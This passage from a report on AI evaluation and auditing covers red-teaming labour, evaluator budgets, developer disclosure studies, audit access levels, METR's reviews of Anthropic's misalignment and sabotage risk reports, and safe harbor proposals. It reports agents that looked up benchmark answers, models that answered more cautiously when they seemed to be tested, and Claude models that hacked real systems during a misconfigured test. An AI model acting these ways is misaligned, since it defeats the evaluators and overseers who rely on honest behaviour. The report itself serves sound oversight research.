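The trial also became outdated quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5 about three quarters of the way through, and the results came out six months after the last session. No one could repeat a trial like this for every new version of every model. Evaluators could run one occasionally and use cheaper tests in between to judge when its results are out of date, though those tests can mislead them.

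### The people who attack models and read the results

Red teamers and content reviewers earn very different amounts for work that can be similarly unpleasant. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that most of the experts it interviewed who had tried to break GPT-4 for OpenAI earned about $100 an hour for 10 to 40 hours of work. The same year, Time magazine reported that workers in Kenya took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labeling passages about child abuse, suicide and torture to help OpenAI build a filter.

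OpenAI had agreed to pay the Kenyan workers' employer, Sama, $12.50 an hour. Sama said this also had to cover its infrastructure, benefits and supervisors. Both reports are more than three years old, so they are a poor guide to today's rates, but they show how much the price of this work depends on who does it and where. Of the three costs, the Kenyan workers' labor falls under repair, since their labels were used to train a filter on what to block.

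Volunteers do some of the testing for free. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, more than 2,200 people attacked models from eight developers in 50-minute sessions. At $100 an hour, their time would have cost about $190,000. Most were probably there for fun, and a few won prizes. But a volunteer with less than an hour is unlikely to find what a paid expert finds in a week, and organizers cannot count on a crowd for each new release.

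The best evidence of psychological harm comes from a related job, content moderation on social media. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims by US moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. The Kenyan workers who spoke to Time also described lasting distress, as did the researchers who searched the LAION images. All of these people chose to come forward, so their accounts cannot show how common such harm is.

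Researchers know much less about red teamers than about content moderators. Pendse and colleagues argued in *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) that red teaming carries its own risks because red teamers often have to play the abuser. A red teamer may have to write the kind of message a moderator reads, such as an attempt to groom a child, and keep improving it until the model complies. A realistic budget for this testing would include counseling and time away from the material, which raise the hourly cost above the wage.

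### Evaluators' budgets beside developers' spending

The UK AI Security Institute is among the best-funded outside evaluators. DSIT, the British government's science and technology department, allotted it £66 million for the year to March 2026 and plans to give it £60 million in each of the next four years, a cut that inflation will deepen. The institute could still pay for the nonprofit's yearly program more than 500 times over, so usage fees are unlikely to limit its work.

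Its US counterpart has had far less. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That year, the nonprofit evaluator METR announced a multi-year grant of about $17 million from the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic donors.

OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, according to press reports of its accounts. That is about $37 million a day, so the British institute's annual budget would have covered less than three days of that spending.

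The comparison is not very fair, because OpenAI's figure includes the cost of building models, which an evaluator does not have to pay. A better comparison would be with what developers spend on testing their own models, but they do not usually publish that figure.

Money also buys less if there are too few experts to hire. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team. He told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that a role missing from the audit team "can't be audited". His rule may be too strict for a test of one narrow ability, but it's a fair warning about audits of a whole company. To hire such experts, an evaluator has to outbid the developers or offer something other than money.

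### Using AI to do the checking

If staff time is the largest cost, the obvious way to save money is to let AI do more of the work. Kapoor and colleagues used AI to help read the records from four of their benchmarks. They found agents that had looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the tasks, and others that had used the wrong credit card to book flights. They also found that one scaffold had leaked answers to the agents, which spoiled results they had already paid for. A small team could hardly have read that many records unaided.

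If AI cut the staff time for each version in the worked example from 80 hours to 20, the year's staff bill would fall from $100,000 to $28,000. Having GPT-6.2 Sol read all the new text in the transcripts would add about $6,000. The total cost would be about $76,000, a little over half the original. The same tools could spare staff from reading the worst material, which may matter more to them than the money.

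Using AI to do the evaluation work can reduce its cost, at least for tests that run entirely on a computer. AI can't replace 153 novices in a laboratory when the question is what novices would do. Someone also has to check a sample of the AI's verdicts, and an auditor who uses one developer's model to judge another's has to consider whether both models miss the same things.

Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. Krywko describes work by the nonprofit lab Transluce, which gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but running more automated tests of the same kind would not remove them.

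Evaluators can also save money by running fewer tasks. Ndzomga proposes keeping only those that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, since tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails reveal little about which agent is better. This cut the number of tasks by 44 to 70% and kept the rankings mostly intact. Even in the hardest trial, the best short list ranked about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. Predictions of the actual scores were much less reliable.

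The ranking is enough for a customer choosing between two agents, but a safety evaluator usually needs the score, because the safer agent may still leak passwords in one run out of ten. The filter also removes the tasks that almost no agent has completed, which are the ones an evaluator should watch for signs of a new and dangerous ability.

### A statistical substitute for retraining

None of this helps with questions that seem to require training a new model. One such question arises in US job discrimination law. If a hiring program favors one group, the employer can defend it by showing that it serves a genuine business need. The person suing must then prove that the employer could have used an equally effective alternative that discriminated less, which for a large AI model seems to require building a competing model.

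Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, worked out a way to show that a fairer model could exist without building it. They describe each model with two numbers. One is its loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are. The other is its fairness gap:

Fairness gap = |average score for group A − average score for group B|

For each size of gap, a model of a given size has a lowest loss it can reach. Plotting that loss against the gap gives a curve called the Pareto frontier. A model on the curve can become fairer only by becoming less accurate. If the employer's model lies well above the curve, a fairer model that is just as accurate should be possible.

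Finding the curve for large models directly would mean training many of them. Cen and colleagues derived a formula in which the curve keeps its shape as models grow and simply moves down:

Lowest loss = C₁ + C₂/N^C₃ + C₂/D^C₄ + shape(gap)

N is the number of adjustable values in the model, and D is the number of examples it learned from. The shape depends on three more constants, which makes seven in all.

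The claimant trains a set of small models, each with a different penalty for unfairness, and plots their losses and gaps. Seven good models are enough in principle, because the formula has seven constants. The claimant then enters the size of the employer's model and of its training data into the formula to get the curve for models of that size.

Suppose the employer's model has a loss of 0.40 and a gap of 0.20, while the curve reaches the same loss at a gap of 0.12. The claimant can argue that the employer could have cut the gap by 0.08 without losing accuracy. Training a few small models might cost very little, so the method could remove most of the expense of making this argument.

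The evidence for the formula is thin so far. Cen and colleagues tested it only on data for 10,000 made-up people, and varied the size of the model but not the amount of data. They also trained far more than seven models, using 100 settings of the penalty and three attempts at each. The formula fitted well, but it also fitted well with other constants.

Cen and colleagues suggest that a claimant might prefer a curve lying just below the plotted points, since no model can beat the true limit. The reasoning is sound, but a lower curve also makes the employer look worse. This could cause trouble in court, because two experts could start from the same small models, draw different curves, and disagree about whether a fairer model was possible.

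The method also works only where both accuracy and unfairness can be measured as numbers, as they may be when a program scores job applicants. It could not show whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to some patients unless people first agreed on how to score the advice, and it cannot assess risks from weapons or hacking.

The claimant still needs the employer or developer to hand over a small sample of the training data and reveal the sizes of the model and its training set. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that a court might not accept a curve as proof, but they hope it could at least persuade a judge to order the fuller access to the model and data that claimants are often denied.

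## What developers report and what outsiders test

Even the shortcut that Cen and colleagues propose depends on what the developer reveals, and developers mostly decide how much to publish. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) provides the first large count of what developers report about their models' effects on people and the environment, and compares it with what outsiders publish.

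### Scoring the reports

The researchers gathered what developers had published with 186 model releases between 2018 and September 2025, including technical reports, system cards and blog posts. They also found 248 later sources, of which outsiders wrote 211 and developers wrote 17. In the other 20, developers had tested rivals' models alongside their own.

Sixteen volunteers with backgrounds in AI research scored the reports on seven topics, using a scale from 0 to 3. They gave a 0 if a report didn't mention the topic, a 1 for a vague statement, such as that the developer checks for bias, and a 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method. A 3 required enough detail for a reader to understand the test and put the result in context. The rules for energy and money were more lenient, since a developer could earn a 1 just by naming its chips and how long they ran. Two people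 independently scored 390 of the items, and their scores matched exactly 85% of the time.

Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' averaged 2.64. The table shows how often the release reports left out each topic and how many outside results the researchers found. Each result is one source's finding about one model, so a paper that tests ten models counts as ten results.

| Topic | What it covers | Release reports silent on it | Outside results |
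|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Stereotypes and demeaning portrayals | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content | Hate speech, violence, cultural offense | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance | Worse results for some groups or languages | 65% | 386 |
| Environment | Energy use and carbon emissions | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy | Leaks of personal or protected data | 83% | 162 |
| Financial cost | The cost of building and running the model | 54% | 164 |
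| Labor | Conditions of data workers and moderators | 92% | 0 |

Only 15 of the 186 release reports (8.06%) mentioned the conditions of the people who label data or moderate content. About half of all outside results concerned sensitive content.

### Why the gap is smaller than it looks

Much of the distance between 0.77 and 2.64 comes from the way the study counts silence. Each release report received a score on all seven topics, which makes 1,302 scores, and 873 of them were zeros. The average for release reports is therefore:

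Average = share of topics covered × average detail where covered = 0.33 × 1.70 = 0.56

The published figure of 0.77 is higher because it also includes reports that developers issued later, which the researchers counted only where they existed.

The researchers found the outside studies by searching for each topic, with terms such as "stereotype" or "carbon", so they included only studies that covered the topic and did not give a zero to academics who never tested a model for bias. A fairer comparison is between 1.70 and 2.64, the scores for how much detail each side gave when it reported anything. Even this comparison favors outsiders, because the researchers kept only peer-reviewed papers and public leaderboards, and a paper on a single topic has more room to explain its methods than a launch document.

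After a regression adjusted for year, country and type of developer, outsiders still had a large lead on six of the seven topics. The regression used the same data, though, so it could not correct for the missing zeros.

In a separate breakdown by company, Reuel and colleagues did count a topic as zero when no outsider had tested that company's models on it. Outsiders still scored higher than the best-known developers, with 2.11 to Google's 1.30 and 1.66 to Anthropic's 0.51. For EuroLLM, a model from a European consortium, the developers scored 0.71 and outsiders 0.29. Outside testers mostly study popular models, so users of less popular ones may have only the developer's own account.

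All these scores measure reporting. A company that tested its model thoroughly for bias but kept the results private would get a 0, while one that published a poor test in full could get a 3. The researchers also left out joint reports with METR, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, because those dealt with subjects such as biological weapons. The study covers only some of the harms that developers and outsiders look for.

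The researchers disclosed that some of them had worked on models in the sample. The scoring does not look slanted in their favor. Hugging Face, which employed one of the lead authors, averaged 0.43, below the average for industry.

### What companies choose to report

Developers used to report more. In the third quarter of 2022, release reports scored an average of 1.25, though only four models came out. By the second quarter of 2025, the average had fallen to 0.28 across 22 models. Over the same period, the score for detail on environmental costs fell from 2.25 to 0.27, and the score for detail on bias fell from 1.50 to 0.32.

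Some of this fall probably reflects a changing mix of developers, since newcomers such as xAI published nothing on any of the seven topics. But established companies also reported less. Meta reported detailed bias tests with its early models, including the first two versions of Llama, but mentioned such tests only vaguely with the most recent release in the study. The researchers saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic.

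The average recovered to 0.66 in the third quarter of 2025, and bias rose back to 1.09. Environmental reporting fell further, to 0.18, and labor stayed at zero. That quarter included only 11 models, so a few careful releases could account for the whole improvement.

The researchers interviewed ten people, five of whom worked at companies, to find out why developers report some topics and skip others. One company employee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." Several interviewees described hateful or toxic output as a threat to a company's reputation, which fits with the fact that developers cover sensitive content more often than any other topic. The same employee called bias "something we downplay" in the current political climate, and another said companies avoid the topic of the environment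 because they don't want to look bad.

The interviews are weak evidence of how common these motives are. The researchers recruited people through their own contacts and showed them graphs of the trends before asking for an explanation. People who are shown a decline and asked to explain it will usually come up with a reason.

A university researcher offered a more innocent explanation, that bias depends on context and good tests for it do not exist. This may be part of the reason, but outsiders had published 465 results on bias without perfect tests. The explanation is more convincing for developers' silence on privacy and labor, where Reuel and colleagues agree that reliable methods are scarce.

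Lack of money doesn't explain the pattern well either. Nonprofit developers scored 0.56 at release, the same as companies, and university groups scored only somewhat higher, at 0.77. Google and Meta had some of the highest averages in the study.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A yearly scorecard shows a similar pattern across a wider range of subjects. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) checked whether 13 companies disclosed each of 100 items, from the languages in the training data to the protection of whistleblowers. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025.

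That fall overstates the change in behavior. The researchers replaced or revised most of the items, keeping only nine unchanged, and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. Only seven companies filled in their own reports, compared with 14 the year before, and the researchers had to search for information about the rest. Among companies scored in both years, Amazon lost 2 points and Anthropic 5, while Meta lost 29 and Mistral 37.

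The table breaks the average down into the share of items that each of four companies disclosed in four areas, which is more useful than the average alone. Mitigations are the safeguards a developer adds during post-training.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How it acquired the data | 25% | 8% | 33% | 100% |
| Computing power, energy and emissions | 0% | 0% | 11% | 100% |
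| Risks | 60% | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| Mitigations | 80% | 80% | 40% | 80% |

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a fair amount about what their models might do but almost nothing about what went into them. Twelve of the 13 companies published results on what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and reported the results at launch. Only IBM released the code and prompts that would let outsiders repeat its risk tests.

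Kevin Klyman worked on both studies, so they are not wholly independent. But they used different scoring methods, and the index let companies correct their scores, which rose by almost 10 points on average as a result. Both found developers especially reluctant to discuss energy and data.

### What system cards contain in 2026

The index covers models current in May 2025. System cards have since become very long. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card for those two models, reports that the card ran to 319 pages. Recent cards give prominence to dangerous capabilities, which the seven topics in the social impact study mostly leave out.

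The summary of Anthropic's May 2026 card for Opus 4.8 begins with tests related to chemical and biological weapons, the automation of AI research, and high-stakes misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions where the damage could be severe. In the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as able to help with known chemical or biological weapons but judged that it fell short of the threshold for new ones. It called that conclusion "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

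OpenAI has also published findings that could alarm customers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

A company that wanted to publish only flattering results would have left these out of its cards. Developers have publicly committed to testing for such dangers, and governments in the United States and the European Union have begun to require them to publish risk thresholds. This fits the interviewee's point about regulation, since companies test and report on the subjects they are held accountable for, even when the results are unwelcome.

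Developers can also run tests for these dangers that their customers cannot. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic blocks Fable, the version on general sale, from certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so an ordinary customer could not repeat the company's weapons tests. Outsiders take part by arrangement, as METR did for the June card. Its results were consistent with Anthropic's view that the model was well below the company's engineers at AI research.

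The cards do cover other harms. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6, for example, includes evaluations of honesty and users' wellbeing. Its April 2026 card for Mythos Preview has a section on crowd workers that is less than a page long. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* lists the size, design, training data and training methods of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed. Readers can therefore learn much more about a model's dangers from a longer card without learning much more about how the company built it.

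### What only a developer can disclose

Anyone who can use a model can test it for bias. Within the developer's limits on access, a researcher can send the same request with different names or in different languages and compare the answers. Tests for hate speech work similarly. The developer has better tools, but outsiders can collect good evidence without its help.

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can measure how much electricity it uses to answer a question, but can't work out from this how much its training used. With a closed model, outsiders can't measure even the electricity used per answer. Reuel and colleagues found no outside results on the environmental impact of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic's own release reports scored zero on the subject.

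Some developers do publish emissions figures. Meta estimated that training Llama 4 produced 1,999 tons of greenhouse gases, but reported zero on a second measure that accounts for its renewable energy. A reader who saw only the second number might have concluded that the training used only clean power.

Developers sometimes lack the facts themselves. One interviewee at a company complained that some providers of computing power would not even give the zip code of their data center. Emissions depend on the local power supply, so they are hard to estimate without knowing the location. Under the transparency index, a company generally gets credit if it admits it does not know and names the supplier that does.

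Outside estimates of a model's cost have a similar weakness. In the social impact study, they almost always scored 1 for detail. Wan and colleagues obtained a breakdown from IBM, which estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million. Processing the data cost $4 million, and searching for good training settings, the final pretraining run, and post-training with its experiments cost $2 million each. An outsider who calculated the cost of the final pretraining run exactly, but treated it as the total, would have underestimated the model's cost by a factor of five.

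Labor conditions are even harder to study from outside, though the zero in the first table overstates the gap. The researchers searched for academic papers and leaderboards, so they would not have counted Time magazine's investigation of Kenyan data workers. Journalists can find some of the workers and publish what they say, but only the developer and its contractors could say how many people did the work, where they lived and what all of them earned.

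Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from being open about data, and that companies may keep details of their computing power private because they see it as a competitive advantage. But IBM disclosed all 34 of the index's items on data, computing power and the other resources behind a model. IBM sells mainly to businesses and built a fairly small model, so it may have had less to lose than OpenAI, but its disclosures show that a company can collect and publish this information.

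### A division of labor, or a cost passed on

A defender of the developers could accept these findings and call the arrangement a sensible division of labor. Developers test for dangers that can only be assessed with secret information or a model without safeguards. Academics and nonprofits test for bias, where a company's verdict on its own product would carry less weight and no single company understands every culture its customers come from. One nonprofit interviewee argued that the whole field needs to work on many of these problems. Five of the 13 companies in the index also disclosed that they give researchers free credits for using their models, which helps pay for outside work.

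This defense is reasonable for bias and sensitive content, which outsiders have the skills to test. But it depends on outsiders having enough money and choosing the right models. Nobody assigned them the work, so they choose what to test based on their interests and grants. This helps explain why one topic accounts for half of their results and why they largely ignore less popular models.

Most outsiders also can't begin testing until after release, when people are already using the model. Developers' own reports can also come late. OpenAI published a fairness evaluation of GPT-3.5 about a year and a half after releasing it, long after customers had decided whether to use it.

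To prove that developers are passing on the cost of testing, critics would have to show that companies have stopped testing or never started, and a study of published reports cannot show that. Meta may still test every Llama model for bias without publishing the results. If so, academics are spending scarce money to discover what Meta already knows, and Meta could prevent this at little expense by publishing. If Meta has stopped testing, outsiders are doing work that it used to do. The interviews suggest that some companies do less than they could, but they cannot show how often.

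Developers cannot pass the cost of studying energy and labor on to outsiders, because outsiders cannot do the work. Even with unlimited funds, a university could not measure the electricity used to train a closed model, or survey data workers it had no way to identify. If the developer does not publish this information, the public goes without it. The division-of-labor defense fails here as well, because only developers can do this work and they usually have not.

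Requiring disclosure would address this more directly than funding auditors. The requirement would burden small developers most, because they have fewer people to collect the figures. Reuel and colleagues propose standard templates and publicly provided tools for reporting energy use, so that each developer would not have to build its own.

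## What outside auditors may see and the risks they take

Even if a developer filled in all of those templates, readers would have to trust its figures. An auditor needs access to check them, and the developer usually decides how much access to give.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) explains how access limits what an audit can conclude. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's internals, and "outside-the-box" access covers documents, code, data and the company's own test results. An auditor with a complete copy of a model still can't tell what data it learned from, and one who has read every company document may have no way to attack the model.

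### Using the product

Anyone with an account can test the product the public uses. For example, a parents' group may want to know what a 14-year-old sees after asking a chatbot app for a crash diet. The group would have to test the app itself, because the company adds instructions and filters that a test of the model alone would miss.

An outside group can prove that a harmful answer occurred, but will struggle to show how often it happens or why. The company can also change the model quickly, as OpenAI did when it withdrew a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Refusals are hard to interpret too. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) point out that an outsider can't tell whether a filter caught the question, the model declined to answer or the app cut the answer off.

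### Black-box access

Through the paid service for programmers, an auditor can often choose a named version of a model and send it thousands of questions. The auditor can then measure, for example, how much less often that version tells patients to see a doctor when their names sound foreign. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least this much access. The results show how the system would behave in practice, and the access carries fewer risks than opening up the model.

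Black-box tests can prove that a fault exists but not that there are none. If 3,000 questions chosen at random produce no failures, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%. A service answering 100 million questions a day could still fail 100,000 times daily. The calculation holds only for the kind of question the auditor sampled, and an attacker will look for more unusual kinds.

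In June 2026, METR tested Mythos 5 before release on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities because it did not have enough difficult tasks ready (METR, 2026). For Mythos 5.1, METR had ten business days of access and could read the model's reasoning. But it based its assessment mainly on what it knew of earlier models and on what Anthropic told it, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee (METR, 2026). The evaluation was only partly independent because it relied so heavily on the company's own information.

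### Access without safety filters

Developers train the models they sell to the public to refuse some requests, and separate filters may block others. Casper and colleagues note that an auditor with only black-box access cannot study the filters apart from the rest of the system.

An auditor needs the helpful-only version of a model, which has no safeguards, to find out whether the model could guide someone through making a known virus if every protection failed. The result shows how much depends on the safeguards, but the auditor can learn how often they will fail only by attacking the model with them switched on.

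Even a model with no filters may have an ability that it doesn't show. Developers try to train harmful skills out of their models, but Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which a little further training on harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety measures. A model's refusal is therefore weak evidence that it has lost the skill.

### White-box access

With white-box access, an auditor can retrain the model to see whether such a skill comes back. They can also read its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it runs. And they can calculate gradients, which show how a tiny change to the input would alter the output. A program can use gradients to search for an input that breaks the model, while a black-box attacker would have to guess. Some of the attacks it finds look like gibberish, so a human tester would be unlikely to try them.

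Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. A black-box auditor could compare thousands of answers, find no difference, and still miss the one topic on which the chatbot panders. A white-box auditor can test whether the model represents users' politics at all by recording its activations during chats with conservatives and liberals, then training a simple program to tell the two groups apart. If the program can't, the model probably doesn't represent users' politics and so can't be adjusting its answers to suit them.

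The program's failure is stronger evidence that the model lacks the information than any number of sample answers, but it is not proof, since a better program might have succeeded. If the program succeeds, that shows only that the model has the information, and the auditor must still find out whether the model uses it.

Anyone can audit an open-weight model. For closed models, Casper and colleagues propose that auditors run their tests on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights. Preventing copying is difficult because some of the numbers an auditor might ask for could be enough to reconstruct parts of the model.

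### Documents, staff and internal use

Auditors cannot learn some things from a model's weights, however closely they study them, such as how much AI is speeding up the developer's own research or whether managers knew about a fault before they released the product. They can learn these things only from the company's records and staff. But the company may choose which records to show, and good records don't guarantee that the model will behave well in a new situation.

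Outsiders had very little access of this kind until recently. As of January 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no outside audit of a closed model that had used more than black-box access and limited documentation such as model cards. Later that year, the LessWrong post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* said that METR seemed to have had no special access to any model since testing GPT-4 and Claude 2 in early 2023.

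METR has since seen much more. Anthropic shared unredacted drafts of its report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For a review the following March, METR (2026) read five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and none of the companies could block its publication. Akinai (2026) reported in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun that in October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same internal access as its own risk assessors.

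### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's reviews of Anthropic in late 2026 show what an auditor can and cannot do with this access. Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering February to July, included a section on misalignment in high-stakes settings. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the blog ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

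Anthropic's argument rested on eight claims. The first was that its models were unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". Others were that severe, widespread, undetected misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from several other kinds of misalignment.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, under an arrangement made before the wider access, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to cut any part of the review or stop its publication. METR reported that Anthropic cut nothing and that its comments led to minor changes but changed none of the conclusions.

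METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on trust in the alignment training or the safeguards. That reasoning holds only until a more capable model arrives, and Anthropic already had a newer model by the time the review came out.

METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" in the models, and it was not confident that the methods behind the rating would detect a higher risk. Some examples that appeared only in the internal version gave METR a lower opinion of one of Anthropic's safeguards than the public evidence did. Someone who read only the public report would probably have been more reassured than METR was and could not have known why.

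METR had previously accepted a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that Anthropic had relied on a weak survey about the use of its models and had counted a missing answer as a "no". It still agreed that the risk was very low because its own tests and other evidence supported that conclusion, but it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

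In November METR published two more assessments, this time with extensive access to non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. However, it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which is a more serious disagreement than any over survey wording.

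The wider access came with heavier redaction. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether the findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

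That list helps, but it does not let anyone else check METR's reasoning. METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same files. The science is also immature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not make structured, standardized safety claims that an outsider could cleanly verify. Until they do, even an auditor who sees everything will be giving an expert opinion, and the public will have to decide whose to trust.

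### The risks of testing without an invitation

METR works by agreement with the companies. Most academics and journalists have no such agreement and test models under the same terms of service as every other customer. Those terms commonly forbid getting around a model's safeguards or making it produce hate speech, both of which a red teamer has to attempt.

A company can enforce its terms by closing an auditor's account. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues wrote that they knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the people involved, but they did describe the case of the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper. Midjourney suspended him repeatedly after he helped show that its image generator produced "visual plagiarism". Suspensions without refunds can soon cost a tester hundreds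 of dollars, and a banned credit card or email address makes it hard to open another account. Losing an account could also halt a researcher's other projects if they depend on it.

This evidence comes from people who chose to do such research, including some with grievances of their own, so it can't show how common suspensions are. Longpre and colleagues themselves say that enforcement is often lax. But the evidence also leaves out anyone who was discouraged from starting.

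The company could also sue. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, allows lawsuits over access to a computer without authorization or beyond what the owner authorized. A section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who get around the technical locks on copyrighted works. It isn't clear that tricking a chatbot with words violates either law. But companies and individuals have used the hacking law against security researchers, and OpenAI argued that The New York Times had in effect hacked ChatGPT when it gathered evidence for its copyright lawsuit.

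Midjourney told users in its terms that if they knowingly infringed someone's copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

Researchers asked for an exemption from the copyright rule so that they could study bias in AI, though an exemption would not have stopped a company from closing a researcher's account. The Librarian of Congress refused in October 2024 on the advice of the Copyright Office, which concluded that the obstacles came from the companies' control of their own platforms, not from the rule.

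Unlike The New York Times, doctoral students usually can't afford to defend themselves. A student may also need an account to finish a thesis, while a senior professor may have tenure, university lawyers and a contact at the company who can restore an account. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helps people get into its access programs.

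Foreign researchers have further reasons for caution. Some violations of both laws are crimes, and someone in the United States on a visa could lose both the court case and the right to stay. Developers also don't offer their models in every country, so a researcher in an excluded country may break the terms just by signing up. Nobody knows how many projects these fears have stopped, because researchers seldom report the projects they decided against.

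### The safe harbor proposal

Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two promises. Under one, a legal safe harbor, the company would not sue anyone who tested its models in good faith and followed its published rules for reporting flaws. It would treat the testing as authorized under the hacking law, drop any claim under the copyright law, and waive the parts of its terms that prohibit such research. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

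A researcher with that promise could still lose an account. The proposal therefore adds a technical safe harbor, under which the company would try not to penalize researchers' accounts and would restore any it suspended by mistake. The company would not restrict research for being against its interests, and it would offer a transparent appeals process.

In return, researchers would report flaws promptly and keep the details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would not harm users or disrupt the service. If they came across other people's data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies.

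A company's promise not to sue doesn't protect researchers from criminal charges. Asking an image generator for some kinds of illegal picture can itself be a crime, even for a researcher testing the filter. Longpre and colleagues wanted governments to address this, and pointed to a 2022 US Justice Department policy against charging people for good-faith security research.

OpenAI adopted part of the proposal after reading an early draft. It already protected people who looked for security flaws, and it extended this protection to "model vulnerability research" and academic research on model safety, though the paper describes the scope as still unclear. Anthropic and Meta also had safe harbors, but they covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into an account. Both companies kept "final and sole discretion" over who was acting in good faith, so a researcher who embarrassed either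 company would have to rely on that company's opinion of their motives. These were the policies in March 2024, and they may have changed since.

### Developers' objections

Developers have good reasons to refuse some kinds of access. A criminal caught making malware could claim to be a researcher, and companies cannot easily tell the two apart. Longpre and colleagues say the protection they propose for researchers would depend on what people did, not who they claimed to be, so anyone who broke the law or ignored the reporting rules would lose it. That would exclude the criminal, but an honest researcher might not know whether the protection applied until after a dispute.

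To make this more predictable, universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and answer for any misuse. The University of Michigan had already played a similar role in research on Meta's social media data. A company could still pick friendly partners and exclude its critics, so someone independent would have to help choose the partners.

Trade secrets and users' privacy become a greater concern when auditors have inside access, because company records may contain private conversations and methods a competitor would like to copy. Casper and colleagues suggest secure rooms on the company's premises and confidentiality agreements like those financial auditors sign. They compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. They also point out that developers often recruit from one another, so a departing employee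 may be a greater threat to a company's secrets than a visiting auditor.

Testing can itself be dangerous. All four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems happened during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but that a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Their usual safeguards against hacking were off, as is standard in such tests.

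Outside scrutiny also helped uncover the full extent of the problem. After its work with METR revealed the fourth incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records and found no other cases as serious. These incidents show that evaluators given access to models without safeguards need strict isolation rules, as do the companies that supply the models.

These objections are strongest against giving auditors model weights, private records or models without filters, and much weaker against promising not to sue people who test a product already on sale. Criminals can already use that product, and its terms of service are more likely to deter researchers who obey them than criminals.

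### The dismissals at OpenAI

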